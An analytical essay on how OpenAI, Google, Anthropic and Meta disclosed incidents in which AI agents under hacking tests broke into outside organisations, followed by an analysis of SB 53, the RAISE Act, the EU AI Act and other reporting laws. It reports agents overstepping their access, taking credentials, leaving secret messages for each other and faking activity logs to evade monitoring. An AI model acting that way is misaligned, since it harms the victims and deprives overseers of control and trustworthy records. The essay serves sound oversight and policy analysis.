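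OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), from 11 to 13 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems, where they took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

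Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and told the public on 16 July, before it knew how bad the damage was. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* quotes the company's statement about its customers' and partners' data: "We are still completing our assessment." Meanwhile, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

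OpenAI contacted the victim the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack, which the company's own models had carried out, had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The technical report gives 17 July.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI says it had no reason then to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies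 realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

According to OpenAI's own dates, it notified Hugging Face about a day after the alert, on the same day that it found the connection. Reuters' reporting, which Forlini cites, is broadly consistent with this, saying that employees began to see signs of trouble over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, is roughly right about the time between the break-in and OpenAI's admission, but its headline suggests that OpenAI withheld the news.

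These dates come mostly from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking prompt. But Hugging Face took part in the 20 July conversation and could have contradicted a false account of it. OpenAI very likely told Hugging Face as soon as it understood what had happened.

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in, not slow to admit it, and was rather lucky to notice when it did. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity that, according to the technical report, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might not have learned of its role until Hugging Face traced the server address.

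### How much of this was voluntary?

OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. By 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI and had reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint now that it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. He might have been less generous if he had worked out OpenAI's role himself.

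The announcement of 21 July is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would admit to something it could hide. The technical report it published later is better evidence, because it contains embarrassing facts that no outsider could have discovered. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the agents' activity, and those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

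Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would have withheld most of this.

But before Hugging Face was attacked, the only outsider OpenAI is known to have told was the software maker. Few companies would announce an internal scare that, as far as they knew, hadn't hurt anyone else. Still, an announcement might have been useful here. Anthropic searched its own records only after reading about the Hugging Face incident, and could have started about two weeks earlier if OpenAI had described the events of 5 July straight away. That would have been too late to prevent Google's incidents, which happened in May.

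OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure to say more. Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that former OpenAI director Helen Toner and co-founder John Schulman had both called for a fuller account. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted 13 points for OpenAI to address. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told journalists the day before that the company was still investigating. OpenAI then promised a technical report but gave no date.

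The 38-page report appeared on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). On the same day, Redwood and METR, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis, which OpenAI had asked them to confine to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. Companies often publish a detailed account after a serious security failure, so OpenAI might have done so without the pressure, though its account would probably have been shorter.

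OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, also had a significant gap. It named Hugging Face as the only outside victim, although the company knew by 20 July that its agents had used an account on another organisation's service, because that was where the company found the Hugging Face credentials. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

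The company may have had a good reason for the delay, such as wanting to tell the owners of those services first, but it could have said on 21 July that other organisations might be affected, without naming them. For a week, anyone who read the statement would reasonably have concluded that only Hugging Face was affected.

### The other incidents

Most of the later cases came from hacking exercises run by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers. In these exercises, a model had to retrieve information from a made-up company. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies during such a test in May. The made-up company had the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access that Irregular had not intended to give it. Irregular told Sabin that the same security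 problems had led to incidents with other developers' models, and that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

Anthropic publicly disclosed its three cases on 30 July. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test of its hacking ability, Wu (2026) reported in *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Google confirmed its cases on 18 September.

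An incident on 18 June at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also took a long time to come out. It became public on 24 September, 98 days later. Reuters reported another incident, which involved a German website. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models while it reviewed cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites.

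| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the victim was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents in accounts on four other services | July | One account by 20 July | Under way by 28 July | 28 July |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | During earlier tests | Between 21 and 27 July | 27 July, with one still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |
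| Meta's model in outside systems | During a test | Probably late July | – | Early August |
| Google's model at three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September, after press questions |
| The Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | – | – | 24 September |

Being slow to notice an incident is a different failing from being slow to report it. The public didn't learn of Google's cases for roughly four months, but Google apparently didn't know about them either for the first two, so only the delay after late July is evidence of how willing Google was to disclose them.

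Using an outside tester also makes it less clear who should disclose a break-in. An anonymous source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for these tests. When one company runs the test and another supplies the model, each could reasonably expect the other to contact the victim. Irregular says it told the developers, and Google says it contacted the affected organisations, but Google would have had nothing to report if Irregular had not told it.

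### Was Google right to say nothing in public?

Google didn't think it had to tell the public about the hacks, according to both Wu and the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Wu reported Google's explanation that its model had stopped when it detected that it was in a real company's systems, and had done no damage. Google also said it had informed the affected organisations and the federal authorities. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the company had worked with the tester to change the testing process.

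This defence is much stronger than the one OpenAI's executives reportedly had in 2023. The affected companies could change their passwords and check their systems, and the authorities could judge for themselves whether the matter was serious. A public announcement might have drawn attention to organisations with weak security. Other developers would also have learned little from it, since Irregular had already told those it considered relevant, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar cases by early August.

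However, much of this defence depends on when Google told the victims, and Adkins' published remarks don't give a date. If Google contacted them in the last days of July, it did most of what they needed. If it contacted them only when the Wall Street Journal started asking questions, they spent weeks not knowing that an outsider could get into their systems. Anyone else could have got in the same way Gemini did, since it guessed passwords until one worked in one of the three cases and found working credentials in a public repository in the other two.

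Google's public account was also slightly more favorable to the company than the Journal's. According to Wu, Adkins said in a statement that the model had obtained login credentials from public information online. That fits two of the cases but doesn't really describe repeatedly guessing a password. The difference is small, but if Google had been the only source, the public would have had only the more favorable account.

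Google's silence also affected the public debate in August and early September about how often AI models break into real systems and which developers could be trusted to test those models. Google was by then one of very few leading developers that had not disclosed an incident, so it may have looked more careful than its competitors. It had told the authorities privately, but that did not correct the impression.

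Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, argued that companies cannot be relied on to come forward, which is too harsh as a claim about every company. Anthropic came forward without waiting for a victim to complain, though it could probably have kept its cases out of the news for some time. OpenAI had just admitted to something worse, which gave Anthropic some cover, but Google had even more cover by August and still didn't come forward.

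Von Arx is right, though, if her point is that the public shouldn't depend on companies' goodwill. Google, one of the four companies, had known about its incidents for weeks but didn't disclose them before the Journal reported them. If the Journal hadn't found out, Google would probably (perhaps 85%) have said nothing about them that year, since it had decided that no disclosure was needed and was unlikely to change its mind.

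### Speed and accuracy

Companies that disclose quickly will get some details wrong or leave some out. Anthropic said its early analysis was constrained because it wanted to disclose promptly. With another week, it might have reached its third victim and learned more about what its models had done, but the public and other developers would have found out a week later.

The first statements about the Hugging Face attack contained such mistakes. OpenAI's said that the models involved included "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded as though the company was about to sell it. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Hugging Face's first notice said that some commercial AI models had refused to help it analyse the attack, but the company didn't identify them as Anthropic's until 27 July. Other security teams would have liked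 to know this sooner, because they might have been relying on the same models in an emergency.

Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had more reason to complain about the early accounts. On 28 July Reuters reported that OpenAI's agent had accessed Modal's systems. The next day, Forlini writes, Hugging Face "quietly updated" its own account to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. The agent had got in through something a Modal customer had left unsecured. The distinction is important for a company that rents out computers, because a customer who read only the first version could have taken their business elsewhere.

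None of these errors seems bad enough to have justified waiting for the full report. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that a changing account isn't a failure of public reporting, so long as the company dates its corrections and doesn't make them silently. He thinks Hugging Face's first notice had the right level of certainty, because it reported what the company had found and admitted that it was still assessing the effect on customers and partners. OpenAI also called its first findings preliminary and put dated updates at the top of the same page. Hugging Face's correction about Modal was less satisfactory by Dubach's standard, if it was as quiet as Forlini suggests.

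Both companies reported in stages. Hugging Face published a short notice three days after the attack ended and a 23-page timeline eleven days after that. OpenAI published a statement the day after it found the connection, added details a week later, and issued its full report 36 days after the first statement. Users could replace their tokens on 16 July without knowing whose agent had attacked Hugging Face, and specialists who wanted a complete reconstruction got one later.

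The need for accuracy also doesn't explain the longest delays. Google said there was no need to tell the public, and didn't claim that it was still checking the facts during those seven weeks. OpenAI's executives reportedly took the same view in April 2023, when they felt sure enough of the facts to present them to the whole staff. A company worried about accuracy can publish a short notice that says what it doesn't know yet.

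### Why these incidents came out faster than the 2023 breach

In 2023, OpenAI was the only known victim of the forum breach, so it controlled nearly all the evidence. Employees knew about the breach, but they risked their jobs if they told a reporter. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation, the victim has its own logs and reasons to disclose the break-in, and it doesn't need the developer's permission to do so.

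Hugging Face's disclosure made a large difference. Its public notice let OpenAI ask whether its data was safe, and its evidence helped OpenAI recognise its own models as the attackers. Even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would probably have found the stolen credentials on 20 July and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face would then have known about the break-in and could have announced it. There was perhaps an 80% chance that the public would have heard about it within two months, much higher than for a theft of OpenAI's own secrets.

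But Hugging Face was an unusual victim. Its security team caught the attack while it was happening, and its business depends on sharing models and data openly. In OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Many organisations would rather not tell customers that somebody got in by guessing a password. None of the three companies that Gemini broke into is known to have spoken publicly before the Journal's report, and the two victims that Anthropic reached couldn't have spoken earlier because they didn't know about the break-ins.

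An outside victim therefore helps the public only if it notices the break-in or is told about it, and is then willing to talk. Having an outside tester also helped, because Irregular's staff knew about several developers' incidents, and a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. No outside organisation is known to have been in that position after the forum breach.

In its first message to Hugging Face, sent within about a day of learning that the company had been attacked, OpenAI asked whether any OpenAI data was affected. Companies that had entrusted information to OpenAI could not ask the same question about the 2023 forum breach until July 2024, unless OpenAI had told them privately.

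## Would today's laws require a breach like OpenAI's to be reported?

If a hacker again read OpenAI's staff discussions of model design and took nothing else, no state law on frontier AI would require the company to tell anyone. Those laws would cover the theft of a complete model only if somebody got hurt. European rules are stricter about stolen models, and a listed company would very likely have to disclose the theft of one publicly.

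The table applies the main laws to three cases, all set today at a large developer like OpenAI. In case A, as reportedly happened in 2023, an outsider reads design discussions but gets no weights or customer data. In case B, an outsider copies the weights of a leading model, with no known harm. In case C, somebody uses the copied weights to injure people.

| Law | A: design discussions read | B: weights copied, no known harm | C: weights copied, people injured | Who hears, and how soon |
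|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes | State emergency office, 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | No | Yes | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | No | No | Yes | State emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Very unlikely | Probably | Yes | Attorney general, 72 hours |
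| EU AI Act by itself | No | Probably not | Yes, if the injuries are serious | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Probably not | Yes | Yes | AI Office, 5 days for a serious breach |
| SEC rule, for listed companies | Probably not | Very likely | Very likely | The public, 4 business days after the company judges the breach material |
| CIRCIA, once a final rule takes effect | Uncertain | Probably | Probably | Federal cybersecurity agency, 72 hours |

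### The definition that three states share

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, which all combine transparency rules, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and each defines that term in the same words. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any one of these events counts:

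1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or copies them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

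A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

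A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers have to report, but in California and New York the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

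These laws would probably not have applied to OpenAI in early 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Today's leading models are almost certainly above it.

### Reading the forum

Case A meets no part of the definition. The hacker did not obtain model weights, nobody was harmed, and the incident did not involve a model's behavior. The definition doesn't mention algorithmic secrets, so even the theft of complete instructions for building a future model would not qualify.

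The three laws also make large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they protect unreleased weights. The framework doesn't have to cover algorithmic secrets either. Developers don't have to promise in their frameworks to report breaches like the one in 2023, though California could fine a developer that made such a promise and broke it.

OpenAI might still have to notify people whose personal information was in the stolen messages. California tightened its breach-notification law in January 2026 and now requires businesses to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. As in 2023, the law doesn't count a discussion of model design as personal information.

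### Copying the weights

Case B is more surprising, because the definition does mention the copying of weights. But copying counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovers its best model has been stolen can lawfully stay silent until that happens.

An ordinary theft of a model would not fit the catastrophic-risk category, because the loss has to come from an incident in which a frontier model does something dangerous. A lawyer might still try to use the category, since the laws define property to include intangible property and a leading model may well be worth more than $1 billion.

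The answer could change if an AI agent committed the theft. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be escaping its developer's control, and an unsupervised agent that took another company's weights would be committing theft under the law. Even then, the developer could argue that it still had its own copy and had lost only some of its share value, which California and New York don't count as property loss.

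All three laws have a faster rule for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover case B, because there must already be a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that a thief was about to use its stolen model to make a weapon, the 24 hours would not start until the thief had hurt someone. A court might read the wording more broadly, and nearly any company would call the police anyway, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

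Each law does, however, prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer whose model weights were stolen could be fined for assuring the public that they were safe, but not for saying nothing.

### Injuries from a stolen model

Case C meets the definition in all three states, and one injured person is enough. California allows the developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York Legislature's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act that sets the deadlines, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes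 an incident has happened.

The laws differ in their wording as well as their deadlines, and both matter. If police found a poisoner's notes and suspected that a stolen model had helped write them, New York and Illinois would require the developer to report as soon as it had good grounds to agree, while in California it could argue that it hadn't yet discovered anything.

The bigger difficulty is that the developer may never find out what was done with a stolen model, because the model runs on somebody else's computers and sends nothing back. Investigators would have to find the model, recognise it and contact the developer, and they would be less likely to look for it if nobody had told them about the theft.

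The developer has to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. In their reporting systems, all three states also ask whether the incident was connected with the company's internal use of a model. None of the states has to release these reports under its public-records law. The agencies will send lawmakers anonymised summaries every year, starting in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

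The state laws therefore require developers to notify the state but not the public, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out about SB 53. Even in case C, the public might hear nothing from the developer or the state.

### How the harm requirement got into the laws

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered case B. The July 2025 text counted any unauthorised access to, or modification or copying of, a model's weights as a reportable incident, even if nobody was harmed (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). It also counted loss of control that caused only financial or property damage, and deception that didn't increase catastrophic risk.

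By September, Senator Scott Wiener's bill was much narrower. The changes limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a second analysis that they were meant to "address opposition concerns".

The July wording had a weakness, because "unauthorized access" would include an employee who opened a file of weights without permission and then closed it. At a company where hundreds of engineers could bypass the controls, as Saunders said of OpenAI, this might have produced many trivial reports. But lawmakers could have removed access from the wording and still required companies to report theft. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, so that requirement would have burdened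 hardly any companies.

Part of the broader version remains in SB 53's whistleblower protection section, where unauthorised access to weights also counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to loss of or damage to property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what the company has to report.

New York went through much the same process. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as lawmakers passed it, covered the theft of weights if the theft provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

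Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a text that borrowed heavily from California's law but kept several New York provisions. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office might use that power to clarify the definition, but a regulator can't normally remove a condition lawmakers wrote into a statute.

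Illinois followed in July with a definition of catastrophic risk that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. California's September 2025 compromise had become the rule in three states, which is one reason to agree with Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, that how California applies its law matters well beyond the state.

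### California and the Hugging Face attack

The definition had its first serious test when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark in September.

Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why this might happen. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the attack had injured nobody and caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage. That left only the deception category, which requires an incident to meet all of its conditions.

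The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's agents might have done so, but the agents might also simply have used every means available to solve the task. In July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The incident must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit the deception. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether models would deceive the company or attack a real business. SB 53 excludes only tests meant to produce the deceptive behaviour, so KQED went too far when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running.

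Arnold and Llerena expected the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to satisfy, because an attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage falls far short of one that kills or injures 50 people. They also criticised the requirement because a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows greater danger to the public until somebody has investigated it, yet the law makes that conclusion a condition of reporting the incident to the state.

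Evidence published after the hearing greatly strengthens the case for deception. METR's analysis in late August found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is a fairly clear way to subvert a developer's monitoring. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which is better evidence of catastrophic risk than Arnold and Llerena had, though it remains doubtful that this condition is met. On the facts now public, there is perhaps a 40% chance that a court would decide OpenAI had to report.

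That question could still reach a court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. Only he can sue for a fine under SB 53, and Snow's opinion doesn't bind him.

The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is true, and the office would learn very little from reports of every phishing email, but it's a poor reason to leave out this attack, one of the first publicly known cases of frontier models hacking another company by themselves. OpenAI apparently saw the gap too, since it asked California that August to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

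The state also can do little to check whether companies report the incidents they should, because each developer first decides whether an incident qualifies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What SB 1047 would have covered

Before SB 53, Wiener wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered the theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, and their escape or accidental release.

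These events did not have to hurt anybody, but each had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general.

In case B, the developer would probably have had to report the theft, because a thief with a powerful model and no safeguards makes such harms more likely. But the company could have disputed that the theft "demonstrably" did so, arguing that its model wasn't dangerous enough or that the thief was a harmless individual. OpenAI's executives reportedly reasoned similarly about their hacker in 2023. Case C would have been clearer, since a thief who had already hurt people with the model would have demonstrated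 the risk.

SB 1047 would very probably not have covered case A. The bill also listed the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which might include a break-in at a staff forum. But it would be difficult to show that reading design discussions had made mass casualties more likely.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, because several kinds of event could trigger it. The bill's text mostly supports him. It listed both kinds of event that occurred in the attack, in which OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked them to do and the controls meant to contain them failed.

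The weak point in Wiener's argument is again the condition about risk, because the attack may have revealed an existing danger rather than increased it. New York's original wording, which required evidence of an increased risk, would have fitted better. Still, a regulator would probably have read the bill broadly after an attack like this one, so there is perhaps a 75% chance that Wiener is right.

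A report under SB 1047 would have added little in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI announced its role within a day of finding the connection. The bill might have mattered more for Google, which told federal authorities about its model's break-ins but waited about seven weeks to acknowledge them publicly. If those break-ins had met the condition about risk, Google would have had to report them to California's attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to suspect them.

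### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and outside estimates put GPT-4 above it.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

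- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Case A doesn't fit this definition, since no AI system malfunctioned or hurt anyone. Case B probably doesn't either, because copying a file isn't an incident "of an AI system" in any ordinary sense, though the AI Office could argue that losing a very valuable model is serious harm to property. Case C fits if the injuries are serious, whereas the American state laws cover any bodily injury.

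The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the Act. The Commission published the code in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they meet their obligations. Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

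The code specifically counts the copying of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether an intruder or the model itself copies them. A company that has signed the code would therefore have five days to report case B. It would also have to report the theft in case C within five days, normally without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

Case A is less clear, because the time limits apply to incidents that involve the company's model, and messages about how to build a model are not the model itself. A cautious company might report anyway, because the code doesn't define precisely what makes a breach serious. But executives who thought as OpenAI's did in 2023 would probably conclude they had nothing to report. The Hugging Face attack fits the code much better than it fits SB 53, because the code's five-day limit also covers cyberattacks in which a model takes part.

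Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these time limits. Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey Article 55, but it could more easily dispute whether a theft without injuries is a serious incident.

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that violate these duties. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

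Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so Europeans wouldn't learn about case B from them either. But Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries that agree to protect it. So American officials could conceivably learn from the EU about a theft in San Francisco that no American law had required the company to report.

### Listed companies

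Only one of these laws requires companies to tell the public about a breach. It is a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted in July 2023, three months after OpenAI's all-hands meeting. A listed company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can omit technical details that would help an attacker.

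The rule already applies to Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A private AI developer comes under it on going public.

In case A, the company would probably decide that the breach wasn't material to investors, since its executives saw no reason to tell the public in 2023. But listed companies sometimes disclose such breaches anyway. In January 2024 Microsoft told investors that Russian state hackers had read the emails of some of its senior leaders, a week after it detected the attack. It filed the notice under the SEC's new rule, although it said the attack had not materially affected its operations. Companies are probably more willing to do this because they fear being sued for staying silent.

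Case B would very likely be material for a company that earns nearly all its money from its models. A thief could sell access to a copy, and customers might doubt that their own data was safe. Materiality would be less clear for Alphabet or Microsoft, which have large businesses besides AI. Case C is more clearly material than case B because injuries bring lawsuits and attention from regulators, which matter to investors.

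The US attorney general can delay a notice if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A foreign government's theft of a frontier model is an obvious candidate for such a delay, so the public might wait longest to learn about the most important breaches.

Even before it goes public, a developer must also describe its risks truthfully to the people who buy its shares. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet for describing security failures as only a possibility when it allegedly already knew about one in its social network, Google+. A company whose model weights had been stolen would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned investors only that a theft might happen.

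### Critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could eventually fill more of the gap. Congress passed it in 2022 to make companies in important industries report major cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. The duty doesn't begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. Without a final rule in force, CIRCIA requires no report in any of the three cases.

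The US government treats 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including information technology but not AI development. The draft would cover most companies in those sectors that exceed the government's size limits for small businesses, as well as companies of any size that sell software or IT services to the federal government. A large AI developer would probably qualify on the first ground (perhaps an 80% chance), and OpenAI would also qualify on the second because it sells ChatGPT to federal agencies.

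The draft would require a company to report an incident that caused a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in its information systems. Copying a leading model's weights would probably meet that test, so case B would count. Case C would too, since the duty depends on the intrusion rather than on what the thief does later.

It is unclear whether Case A would have to be reported. A company might argue that one staff forum is a small part of its systems, while CISA might reply that the forum held some of the company's most valuable secrets. The draft also covers unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or software supplier, even if the loss isn't substantial, so the answer could depend on how the hacker got in. OpenAI has never explained how the hacker got in during the 2023 breach.

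These reports would also be exempt from public-records requests. But CISA has to pass them to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, so the government could have used its own intelligence to check OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual.

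## When no reporting duty applies, how does the public find out?

The public learned of the 2023 breach about fifteen months after OpenAI told its staff, and only because insiders talked to a reporter. No American state law on frontier AI would require a company to report such a breach today, so an insider would probably have to reveal the next one too. Government investigators, members of Congress and outside researchers have questioned OpenAI since then, but they usually start from an incident that is already public.

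### Why insiders kept quiet

After the all-hands meeting, a few hundred people could have told the press about the breach. Some presumably agreed with the executives that it wasn't important, but employees also had a financial reason to avoid trouble.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused, although he wrote in a statement reprinted by Zvi that he stood to lose the equity he had already earned if he didn't sign within 60 days. OpenAI at first said only that it did not intend to enforce these terms. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois later said it had voided them for all current and former employees in May 2024, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

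This change helps former employees who want to criticize OpenAI's security, but not those who want to reveal a break-in that the company has kept secret, because ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover that information.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies tried to change this with an open letter on 4 June 2024, a month before the Times article. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

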